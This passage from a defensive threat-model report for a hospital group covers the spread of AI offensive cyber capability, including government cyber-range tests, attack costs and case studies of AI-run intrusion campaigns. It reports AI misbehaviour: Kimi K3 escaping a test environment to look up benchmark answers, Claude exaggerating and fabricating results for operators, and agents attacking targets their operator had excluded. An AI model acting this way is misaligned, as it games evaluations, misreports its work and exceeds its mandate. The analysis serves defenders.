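Even so, the draft would give Beijing a way to stop a release. A general model that is good at programming can also find vulnerabilities and write malicious code, so the effect would depend largely on whether officials treated it as an ordinary large model or as one of the hacking technologies. If they treated it as a hacking technology, Chinese developers might offer their best models only as closed services. Attackers would keep the models they had already downloaded but would have to wait for a developer elsewhere to release a better one. The hospital group should watch for a change in Chinese releases, but it has no reason to lower its estimate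 now.

### Does a lack of chips mean a lack of capability?

Supporters of chip controls sometimes argue that if a hostile country lacks chips, its hackers lack the capability. This argument has some merit, because training frontier models takes large clusters, and developers use many more chips on experiments before the final run. If the controls slow Chinese developers down, they also slow down every criminal who relies on Chinese open-weight models, including those in countries with no chip restrictions. Even a few months' delay would give the hospital group time to replace a scanner or separate the laboratory's connection from the rest of its network.

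Fewer chips also mean fewer agents running at once. If one eight-chip server could run 20 agents (an invented figure), a service with 8,000 chips could run 20,000, and with half the chips it could run 10,000. The service would then have to choose its targets more carefully and might leave out a small hospital, but if it still attacked the hospital, the attack would be no weaker.

The argument fails when applied to a particular attacker rather than a country. An intelligence service can have plenty of chips during a national shortage, because it can expect to be supplied before online shops are. If a million restricted chips did reach China, the roughly 760 at the new rule's threshold would be less than 0.1% of them. An attacker who downloads a model also doesn't need a training cluster. The developers have coped so far too. Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro under the controls, so it had enough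 chips to do so.

A narrowing diffusion lag does not prove that the controls have failed, because nobody can observe what the lag would have been without them. The lag, which critics of the controls point to, is the number of months between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well. Suppose it fell from ten months to five. Without the controls it might have fallen to two, in which case they gave defenders three extra months, or it might have fallen to five anyway.

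The lag also changes for reasons unrelated to chips. It is measured from the closed model's release, so if a vendor holds back a finished model for three months while its competitors keep working, the lag shrinks by three months. Distillation can also shorten it, and a developer's decision to stop publishing weights would lengthen it. A change in the lag is therefore weak evidence of whether chip controls have succeeded.

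The effect of the controls is also hard to measure because developers use chips for years after buying them. A model released in 2026 partly reflects the chips its developer could buy in 2024. Better evidence would come from comparing developers with similar staff and methods but different access to chips, or from records of training runs that developers postponed or shrank because they lacked chips. If, after February 2027, Chinese developers that relied on rented chips fall behind those that own chips, the November rule will be a plausible cause.

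### Entering a chip control in the threat model

In a threat model, an export control on chips counts as a possible delay or a limit on scale, but never as proof that an attacker lacks a tool. The weight it deserves depends on the attacker.

| Attacker | Possible delay | Possible limit on scale |
|---|---|---|
| Lone operator | In the next open-weight model, if its developer is short of chips | None that matters, since one rented server is enough |
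| Criminal group | The same | Slight, through higher rental prices in a very large campaign |
| State service in an embargoed country | In training its own model or getting one from a domestic developer | Real but unmeasured, on how many agents it runs at once |
| State service elsewhere | Little or none | Little or none |

A delay changes the date by which the hospital group expects an attacker to have a better model, while a limit on scale changes the estimated chance that the attacker will target the group. Neither reduces the harm after a break-in or justifies allowing more time to patch the record system.

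For the state service, the hospital group could write: "Chip controls may delay this attacker's next model and may limit how many organisations it attacks at once. We do not know by how much. We assume that it already has Kimi K3.1 Pro and enough computing power to use it against us." To check the rest of the document, the group can delete every mention of chip controls and see whether any attack it rated "unlikely" now looks likely. If one does, that rating needs better evidence.

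## How fast offensive tools spread

A control that delays attackers is of little use to the hospital group unless the group knows roughly how long the delay will last. Two well-known cases show what makes hacking tools spread quickly or slowly. For AI models, government testers in Britain and the United States also estimated the speed directly, as a diffusion lag, several times in 2026.

### Metasploit and EternalBlue

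In 2003 the security researcher H. D. Moore released Metasploit, a free program that stores exploits in a common format. Published exploits had often been hard to reuse, because each worked against particular versions of a program and did one fixed thing after getting in. Metasploit separates the exploit from the payload, the code that runs on the victim's machine afterwards, so a user can choose one of each from a list. This let people run exploits they could never have written themselves.

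The spread of Metasploit still had limits. A skilled person had to write every exploit in it, and most of them targeted flaws that software makers had already patched. A hospital that installed patches promptly was therefore protected against most of the collection.

EternalBlue was an exploit for a flaw in the file-sharing part of Windows. The US National Security Agency reportedly kept it secret for more than five years. Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March 2017, and on 14 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. Four weeks later, on 12 May, the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread around the world. NotPetya, a destructive attack that began in Ukraine, followed on 27 June.

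Secrecy kept EternalBlue from spreading for years, but it spread within weeks once the Shadow Brokers published it. It was a finished tool, so attackers only had to attach it to software that copied itself from machine to machine. Researchers soon added it to Metasploit. By then the patch was the main obstacle, and many organisations had not installed it. Britain's National Audit Office found that WannaCry disrupted at least 81 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England, and that every infected organisation was running unpatched or unsupported Windows. A 30-day patching deadline would have closed the flaw about four weeks before WannaCry. It would have been less reliable against NotPetya, which also used stolen passwords to reach patched machines.

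*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND Corporation study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, gives the best figures on how long private exploits used to last. It covers about 200 exploits for flaws unknown to the software makers when the exploits were written. Building a working exploit took a median of 22 days after a flaw was found. The flaws then stayed out of public view for 6.9 years on average, though a quarter became public within about 18 months. In a typical year, outsiders found under 6% of them. The exploits all came from one private supplier, so they may not be typical, and the figures date from a time when only skilled people could look for flaws. AI models that make it easier to search for flaws will probably shorten these lifetimes.

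Anyone can copy a published model, so it spreads as easily as EternalBlue did. Microsoft's patch made EternalBlue useless against any machine that installed it, but no patch can protect machines against a model in the same way, because the model can write exploits for other flaws. Defenders therefore get most of their preparation time before anyone publishes a comparable model.

### How testers measure the lag

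Testers run open-weight and closed models on the same tasks. For each open-weight model, they find the earliest closed model that did about as well and measure the time between the two releases.

Deciding what counts as a match takes some judgement. AISI compares average success rates on its own tasks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, places models on a single ability scale using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates task difficulty and model ability together. On this scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model that solves a task half the time would solve it about 91% of the time with 400 more points.

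The choice of tasks can change the estimated lag. In an earlier NIST comparison, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40.0 on Cybench, a set of security tasks, against 46.9 for Claude Opus 4. On CVE-Bench, another set, the gap was wider, at 50.5 against 66.7. Someone who used only Cybench would have estimated a shorter lag.

### The July 2026 measurements

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new estimate is based on two open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and two kinds of test.

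The first test had 70 short tasks, including finding and exploiting flaws, breaking ciphers and working out what a program does without its source code. AISI graded them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen required a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 required one to three years in the field, 19 required three to ten years, and eight required more than ten. Each model got five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

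The second test used The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a small, weakly defended company. Mythos Preview had been the first model to take it over. The range has about 20 machines on four connected networks, and the attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model even when it was new.

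AISI gives the range less weight than the short tasks because it has fewer ranges to compare. A stalled run is also hard to interpret, because the model may lack the skill for the next step or may have lost track of a long plan. Better software around the model could help with the second problem.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found a four-month lag in hacking ability, using its own method, which matched the model to Opus 4.6. In general ability, GLM-5.2 was closer to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of about six months. It was still far below the newest closed models. On ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, it scored 21.4%, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

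Later in July the two governments tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench and The Last Ones. ExploitBench covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch, and builds the most powerful exploit it can. It earns partial credit for intermediate steps, such as making the program crash. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target.

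Kimi K3 earned 32% of the available credit and GLM-5.2 earned 24%. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The gap was wider at the last stage, which Kimi K3 never reached and the best models reached on 20 flaws on average. On the range, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

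These results give two very different estimates of the lag. Kimi K3 had not caught up with Mythos Preview in average performance, but an open-weight model first completed the range little more than three months after Mythos Preview did. The first complete success may matter more when an attacker can easily try again, because one success is enough.

If Moonshot distilled Kimi K3 from Claude, that may explain why the model was weak at writing exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that Anthropic's filters would have kept most advanced hacking out of Claude's answers. In that case, a vendor's filters lengthen the lag for hacking in particular. The effect was brief, since Moonshot's next model was far better at writing exploits.

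### The December 2026 test

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training. In December, the model matched Claude Mythos 5 on three cyber ranges that, according to the AI Security Institute, were new and had stronger security than the range called The Last Ones. Both models used the same standard hacking tools and had no internet access.

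Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, describes the first test range, Doing Life, which imitates a small company that follows basic security guidance. Every machine has antivirus software, and the company has turned off weaker ways of logging in. The model starts inside the network and has to complete 23 steps. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed all of them in three of ten attempts and reached step 20 on average. Mythos 5 did so in two of ten attempts and reached step 19 on average.

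In the harder version, Doing Life Advanced, the model starts outside the network with no password, and its only way in is a vulnerable website. The machines behind the website have current patches, and user accounts have fewer privileges. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed this attack once in ten attempts. Mythos 5 never completed it, but its best run reached step 21 of 23.

Neither model took over Zero Energy in 12 attempts each, unlike OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

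With so few attempts, chance could have affected the results considerably. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and two in ten with one from about 3% to 56%. Kimi K3.1 Pro could therefore be noticeably better or worse than Mythos 5 on Doing Life. Neither model completed an attack on Zero Energy, but twelve failures do not rule out a success rate of up to about one in four.

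### How the July and December results fit together

The lag of open-weight models hardly changed between the two tests, even though the best of them looked far behind in the joint test in July and one had matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 by December. That model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, which Anthropic had restricted in June. This gap is within the range that AISI had estimated in July.

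| Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Test | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 70 short tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | The Last Ones | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Mythos 5, June 2026 | Three new ranges | 4½ months |

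The closed models made a large jump in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A lag of four to seven months would put the same jump in open-weight models between August and November. Kimi K3 came out in July, before that window, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out within it. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would repeat the jump, but they have now done so, at least on simulated networks.

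A defender who reads only the most recent test can misjudge the trend. Just after a jump in the capability of the best closed models, open-weight models look far behind. A few months later they seem to have caught up suddenly, even if the time lag between the two has stayed the same.

A shorter lag also doesn't necessarily mean a smaller difference in ability. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* cites AISI's estimates of how fast the length of hacking tasks that models can finish with 80% reliability is growing. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months. At the earlier pace, a lag of eight months (the middle of the 2025 range) meant that closed models could handle tasks twice as long as open-weight models could. At the later pace, a lag of five and a half months means tasks about 2¼ times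 as long. This rough calculation suggests that open-weight models are about as far behind in ability as before, while both groups are improving faster.

### What an attack costs

AISI also reported that, in July, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. It based these figures on the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models on other companies' servers, so the real costs may have differed. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In a similar comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28.

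Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $42, but an attacker also pays for failed attempts. If failed runs cost about the same, the total cost per success is about $140 on Doing Life, where three runs in ten succeeded, and about $420 on the harder version. Both totals are still trivial next to a ransom and much less than the cost of several days of an expert's time. On the much more secure Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost about $50, and Thesis9 reports that all 12 of Astra's attempts succeeded.

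The Kimi figures are for Moonshot's own service, where Moonshot could in principle notice an attacker and close the account. An attacker who wants privacy has to find hardware that can run a very large model. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters would fill the memory of about 20 H200 chips, so the model would need three of the eight-chip servers that Saxe describes for GLM-5.2. A version compressed to half that size would need two. A lone operator could rent these servers for a short time, but a criminal group that shared them among many attacks would get more for its money.

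At $420 per success, an attacker could afford to try every hospital in a region, but that price does not include the work of choosing victims, hiding from a security team or collecting a ransom.

### Removing hacking material from training

Moonshot tried to limit how much its public model would help attackers. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) explains that the model's ability to find and exploit flaws grew steadily during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. It removed both from the training of the public version and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

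It then measured the effect with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in widely used software such as the Linux kernel, the core of many servers' operating systems. The model gets the source code, the program and a short hint, and has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the version Moonshot released solved 81%.

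Moonshot's removal of hacking skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but most of the ability remained. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% of the same tasks, so the success rate would have risen by about 57 percentage points without the removal and still rose by about 48 with it. A model that is very good at programming can evidently learn much of what it needs to write exploits from ordinary code. Moonshot also reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, scored 85.7%, compared with 81% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so an attacker could download the DeepSeek model instead.

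The 81% is hard to compare with other results. Kimi K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks but never achieved arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench, so Moonshot's test must be easier or reward different skills. Kimi K3.1 Pro is clearly much better at writing exploits than Kimi K3 was, but AISI did not test this skill in December, and whether the model has caught up with Mythos 5 is not known.

No one has shown how long the effect of the removal will last, either. Anyone with the weights can train the model further, and Moonshot's own unfiltered version shows that training on security exercises raises the score. Training a model this large takes many chips and some expertise, so a state service or an AI company is more likely to do it than a gang. But if even one group publishes the result, everyone else can use it.

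There is some evidence that removal can last. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed material about biological weapons from the training data of small models, and the models resisted fairly long attempts to teach it to them again. But they filtered the data from the start of training, whereas Moonshot filtered only the later stages. Their models could also still use the dangerous information if someone supplied it along with a question. Hacking ability may be harder to remove because it depends less on particular facts and more on general programming skill. The hospital group should treat Moonshot's removal as a small and possibly temporary reduction.

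### Is the true lag longer or shorter?

The interval that matters to a defender runs from the day a closed model shows a new ability to the day attackers can use that ability freely. The published lag only approximates this interval, with some errors that overstate it and others that understate it.

The tests make the lag look longer than it is. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not tune its set-up for them, as a determined attacker would. Testers may also overlook the best open-weight model. For instance, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash may have been better at writing exploits than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

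Token limits probably have the same effect. Each model in a test gets the same number of tokens, but an attacker on a budget gets more of them from a cheaper model. The $85 that pays for one full run with Opus 4.6 would buy about 185 million tokens from GLM-5.2, or 7 billion from V4-Pro. Yellow reports that the leading closed models were still improving when they hit AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, so extra tokens can help a strong model, but they may not help a weaker one that is stuck. The limit made no difference on the short tasks, where AISI found the same matches with 50 million tokens per task.

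Other features make the lag look shorter than it is:

- Testers may declare a match too early. With ten attempts per model, an open-weight model that is somewhat worse can easily look equal.
- Developers may have trained on public test questions, which raises scores without raising ability. CAISI found GLM-5.2 well below Opus 4.6 on a programming test that it had kept private. Kimi K3 even escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online, as Constantin recounts.
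- The choice of closed model matters. Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview. If Kimi K3.1 Pro also matches Mythos Preview and no better, the count should start in April, which makes the lag about six and a half months.
- Attackers do not start using a model on the day it comes out. They have to find servers, connect the model to hacking tools and learn what it does well. Criminals already use open-weight models in real attacks, so this step is getting shorter.

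The lack of defenders on the ranges could bias the measured lag between closed and open-weight models in either direction, but only if one kind of model is better at avoiding detection. If closed models are stealthier, open-weight models would take longer than the measured lag to become equally dangerous to a closely monitored network. For the hospital group, the measured lag is probably about right.

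Release dates can also mislead because AISI tested the closed models with their safeguards off, and few criminals could use them that way. A gang with only an ordinary Anthropic or OpenAI account had never had a model as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro without restrictions, so it did not lose an advantage over defenders by having to wait for that model. For such a gang, the release of an open-weight model matters most, and the hospital group can use the lag to estimate when that will happen.

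The errors bias the estimate in different directions, and none seems large enough to overturn the measurements. Four to seven months is a reasonable central estimate of the lag, but three to ten months is a safer range for decisions where a mistake would have serious consequences. The lower end is roughly how long an open-weight model took to repeat Mythos Preview's first success on The Last Ones. The upper end is the longest lag that AISI measured in 2025, which could return if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best weights.

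The hospital group can apply this to the models that beat Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra was out by 23 October 2026, when Moonshot compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with it. Counting from that date, the group should expect an open-weight model of similar ability between late February and late May 2027, with late January and late August as the outer limits. This agrees with the NCSC forecast that Martin cites. If the group needs six months to move its scanners onto a separate network, it should already have started.

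## What recorded attacks using AI show

The hospital group can use the diffusion lag to estimate when attackers could have a given model. It has to study recorded attacks to find out which models attackers actually use and what they achieve with them. Investigators have reconstructed only a few of these attacks in detail, and they could often do so because an attacker was careless.

### The PaperCut campaign

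PaperCut is software that schools, libraries and offices use to manage printing. On 27 August 2026, its maker issued emergency patches for two flaws that attackers were already exploiting, according to SC Media. Together, the flaws let a stranger on the internet take over the server running PaperCut. Four days later, an attacker who probably speaks Russian began using AI to exploit them on a large scale. The security firm GreyNoise, which runs decoy machines to attract attackers, had been tracking one of this attacker's internet addresses since early July.

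The attacker ran a DeepSeek model inside Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, which also works with other companies' models. The attacker did not use any OpenAI models.

The attacker set up an empty workspace at 14:44 UTC on 31 August. The agents compared PaperCut's patched and unpatched versions, developed an exploit, tried it on test servers and compiled a list of targets. They broke into a real server in Australia at 18:39, just under four hours after the start. A little over two hours later, they had administrator control of all the Windows machines and accounts on that victim's network. The mass campaign began at 08:30 the next morning. Hundreds of agents broke into 11 organisations in the first 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour.

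By the afternoon of 2 September, the attacker had taken over at least 440 PaperCut systems in 48 countries. GreyNoise identified 395 organisations that ran them. Nearly half the systems were in education, probably because schools are PaperCut's main customers. A hospital with a 30-day patching deadline could have been exposed throughout the campaign.

| How far the attacker got | All systems | Healthcare and social care |
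|---|---|---|
| Took over the PaperCut system | 440 | 8 |
| Collected login details | 280 | 3 |
| Collected further secrets from Windows or the network | 147 | 2 |
| Gained full control of the network | 12 | 0 |

The attacker gained full control of only 12 victims, but the other 97% cannot all be counted as failed attempts, because GreyNoise found that the attacker left some victims alone for days after breaking in. Where the attacker did gain full control, it took between 5 and 144 minutes. Ordinary precautions also made a difference. One route to full control worked only where the victim had not patched flaws from 2021, and another only where PaperCut ran with an administrator's rights over the network or on the machine that manages the network's accounts. In at least one case, a Cloudflare web application firewall, which blocks suspicious requests before they reach a server, stopped the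 attack at the start.

A second firm found the same campaign independently. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes how its researchers contained an attack on one PaperCut server and traced it to a folder the attacker had left open to the internet. The folder held notes in which the AI assistant recorded finished work, obstacles and next steps, so that a later session could carry on. The notes mention a user who asked for particular work and interrupted a long scan, so a person was still directing the work. They also list 291 failed targets on 1 September, sorted by what had gone wrong.

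Blackpoint thought that AI mainly saved human effort and that the exploit technique was not especially new. Once an attacker has a reliable exploit and a list of targets, ordinary software can attack many of them at once, as WannaCry did in 2017. GreyNoise's figure of 26 seconds is therefore little evidence of what AI added. Its figure of four hours matters more, because in that time the agents did research and programming that would otherwise have needed a skilled person. Even so, somebody was exploiting the same flaws before the patches came out, so PaperCut's customers already faced a considerable baseline risk.

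The agents also attacked organisations that their operator had meant to spare. The operator had excluded 28 countries, including Russia, China and Brazil, but 20 of the 440 systems were in those countries. GreyNoise does not know why. A hospital should therefore be cautious about assuming that it is safe from a gang that does not want to attack hospitals.

### An operator whose agent failed

Unit 42 at Palo Alto Networks investigated a Chinese-speaking operator in Zhuhai who also relied on DeepSeek. In May 2026, the operator gave an agent a task over Telegram. The agent chose its own targets, and Unit 42 recovered no further instructions from that session.

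The agent began with a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It found 84 Langflow servers on the internet. One ran a vulnerable version, but its settings blocked the attack. The agent gave up on Langflow, compared ten other product families and chose n8n, a program for automating office tasks. There were about 25,000 n8n servers in China alone. The agent sampled about 100, checked roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. The exploit needed a web form that anyone could use without logging in, and none of the three had one. A scan of more than 50 other servers also found nothing.

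The operator did better by hand than with the agent. In separate manual attacks, the operator took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 servers belonging to others. The operator also returned to a government body in Malaysia over several days, whereas the agent never persisted in this way.

Palo Alto Networks concludes that the workflow "confirms a functional, end-to-end autonomous offensive capability" and that the attack failed only narrowly. The second claim is partly right, because the attack would have succeeded against servers with weaker settings. However, the agent had chosen its n8n exploit largely because it was popular on GitHub, and noticed only later that few servers met the conditions for using it. The PaperCut attacker tested an exploit in a private lab before using it widely, and intervened when something went wrong. Both attackers used DeepSeek, so this preparation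 may explain the difference in results better than the choice of model does.

The case also provides some evidence on whether safeguards deter attackers. The operator had set up Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but used it only to check that the connection worked. There were signs that the operator used Codex in folders for developing exploits, and some of these folders matched the successful manual attacks, so AI may have contributed to those as well. The conversation logs did not survive. OpenAI confirmed that, before Unit 42 shared its findings, its safeguards had refused requests and it had disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign.

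Unit 42 thinks the Western vendors' controls probably pushed the operator towards DeepSeek. Price and familiarity could also explain that choice. If Unit 42 is right, the controls may have left the operator with a less effective tool, though they did not stop them.

### Claude in a state-linked campaign

A year before Google reported attacks that ran without human direction, state-linked hackers used a commercial model to carry out most of an operation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company believes works for the Chinese state. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed the group using Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. It banned the accounts, notified victims and investigated how far the group had got.

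Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the technical work, including looking for flaws, writing exploits, testing stolen passwords and sorting data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude's output also exaggerated results and sometimes included false ones, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check it.

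The group used Claude, whose vendor could monitor the group's activity, although one might expect a state service to have a more private tool. This suggests that Claude was better for the purpose than anything else these operators had in 2025, but we can't infer from it what other parts of the same state had.

DeepSeek's V4-Pro has matched a later Claude model on short tasks, so much weaker attackers can now get a comparable model without an account.

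Outsiders have less evidence to check here than in the PaperCut case. GreyNoise published internet addresses and file fingerprints that other firms could look for, and Blackpoint had independently identified the same address. Anthropic did not publish such details, so the figure of 80 to 90% and the link to China depend on the company's interpretation of its own records.

### Google's patch-to-exploit finding

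In November 2026 Google reported a tool it calls exploit_agent. The tool compares the code of widely used web applications before and after each patch, identifies the flaw the patch fixes, drafts an exploit and runs it. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, notes that two months earlier Google had seen no fully autonomous attacks of this kind on real targets.

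Google's researchers found the tool on a server that its operators had left exposed. They identified the operators as Russian speakers from comments in the code, but did not name a group or a state (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Stolen data on the server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. The tool was connected to several frontier models and to models running on local hardware. "Frontier" could mean any leading model on public sale, so this does not show that the operators had a restricted one.

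The evidence that the tool ran without human help is stronger than the evidence that it worked well. The same server held scripts for guessing passwords and for keeping control of hacked websites, so some of the stolen data may have come from older methods. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) quotes a label in the configuration file that calls the tool a "pilot". Many AI-written exploits also fail. After developers of the web programming language PHP patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most did not work.

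Other attackers use AI frameworks for only part of an attack. Google saw one called CAIRN in an intrusion at an American aerospace organisation, and a modified version of another, PentAGI, in scans of organisations across Asia. On 13 November the FBI warned about a third, ARTEX, which attackers had used since at least August against sectors including healthcare. All three are free, open-source tools for security testing. Google says that such frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", which fits Irregular's finding that the models it tested were much weaker at evading detection than at breaking in. A hospital is more likely to benefit from this weakness if someone is watching for alarms at night.

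In another case Google described, a criminal broke into an organisation's cloud account and ran a set of AI agents there. The attacker planned, built and carried out a mass theft of login details in under six hours, ITPro reports. An attacker who runs agents on a victim's cloud account does not have to pay for the computing, so rental prices may not always limit a lone operator.

### The Binance theft

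The case with the largest loss involved little AI on the attackers' side. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews, and found that the attackers had hijacked an AI tool.

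The AI tool used in the Binance theft belonged to Binance itself. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that this was the only new element of the attack, and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, restricting the attackers' access to strong models would have done little to prevent the theft.

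These cases show that attackers who take their time can cause enormous harm by deceiving staff, which counts against any premise that criminals need a model as good as Mythos Preview. They also show that an attacker who gets in may find AI tools already running, with access to internal systems. If the hospital group gives an AI assistant access to patient records, it should include that assistant in its list of access states, because an attacker without a model of their own could take it over.

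### How attacks come to light

| Case | AI model or tool | How investigators learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| PaperCut, 2026 | DeepSeek model in Codex | Decoy machines and an open folder |
| Zhuhai operator, 2026 | Mainly DeepSeek | The agent exposed the operator's files |
| State-linked group, 2025 | Claude | The vendor's records |
| Google's exploit_agent, 2026 | Several frontier and local models | An exposed server |
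| Hacker of at least 14 companies, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | Files left on a hacked server |
| Binance, 2026 | The victim's own AI tool | The victim's investigation |

In four of the six cases, investigators learned important details because an attacker or an agent left files where others could find them. The Zhuhai operator deleted exploits after use and switched off Codex's conversation logs, but the agent, responding to a Telegram command, then started a file server in the wrong folder and put everything online. Attackers who avoid such mistakes are missing from the record, and state services probably avoid them more often than lone operators do.

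These mistakes can also make AI look more important than it is. Agents keep notes, plans and logs, from which investigators can see exactly what the AI did. People who attack by hand leave fewer such records, so an attack is more likely to become a published case if investigators find an agent's notes than if it was an ordinary break-in with a stolen password.

Vendors' records have a different bias, because they miss attacks that use self-hosted models. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on the company's work for hacked organisations, its own research and activity on Gemini, its family of AI models. Google can directly see misuse of Gemini, but it will learn that an attacker used a self-hosted model only if it investigates the victim or finds the attacker's server.

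A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose attackers run 100 campaigns with closed models and 300 with models they host themselves. Vendors detect 20 of the closed-model campaigns, and attackers' mistakes expose another 2% of each group. The public would hear of 22 campaigns with closed models and six with self-hosted ones. Judging by the published cases, attackers would seem to use closed models almost four times as often as self-hosted ones, when they actually used them a third as often.

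However, an attacker who uses an open-weight model does not necessarily host it. The Zhuhai operator used DeepSeek's own service, so the company could have kept records, but these help defenders only if the company looks for misuse and shares what it finds. GreyNoise's summary of the PaperCut campaign does not specify where the attacker ran the model, so the campaign shows that attackers use open-weight models, but not that they have the hardware to run them privately.

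Most of the firms that publish these cases also sell security products. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) announces the November findings on a page that promotes Google's AI defence product, and Palo Alto Networks lists its products in its report on the Zhuhai case. AI vendors have mixed motives for reporting misuse, since a report embarrasses them but also shows that their monitoring works.

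A report with a commercial motive can still be useful, but its counts are a better guide than its headline. Palo Alto Networks disclosed that the agent had failed everywhere it tried, and GreyNoise disclosed that a firewall had blocked the PaperCut attacker. Both details are more credible because they weaken the case for alarm, which runs against the companies' commercial interest. Confirmation by a competitor or a victim is stronger evidence still, and PaperCut has the clearest example among the AI-run campaigns in the table.

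### From the cases to the access states

These sources don't establish how common AI-assisted attacks are. Estimating their share would require a representative sample of attacks and knowing whether each attacker had used AI, which victims can rarely tell. Google's chief analyst told ITPro, "We can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity." This is a reasonable planning assumption, but it would be true even if most attackers used AI only for minor tasks such as correcting spelling. The FBI's warning about ARTEX names the sectors that attackers have targeted, but this doesn't show how common such attacks are.

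The hospital group can still use the cases to check its threat model by noting next to each access state whether anyone has seen it in a real attack.

| Access state | Evidence from recorded attacks |
|---|---|
| An open-weight model of mid-2026 | Observed at scale in the PaperCut campaign, including against healthcare |
| A public closed model with safeguards on | Observed in the 2025 Claude campaign and the hacking of at least 14 companies |
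| Kimi K3.1 Pro without safeguards | Not identified in these cases; anyone can download it |
| The best closed models without safeguards | Not identified in these cases; outsiders did get into Mythos Preview |

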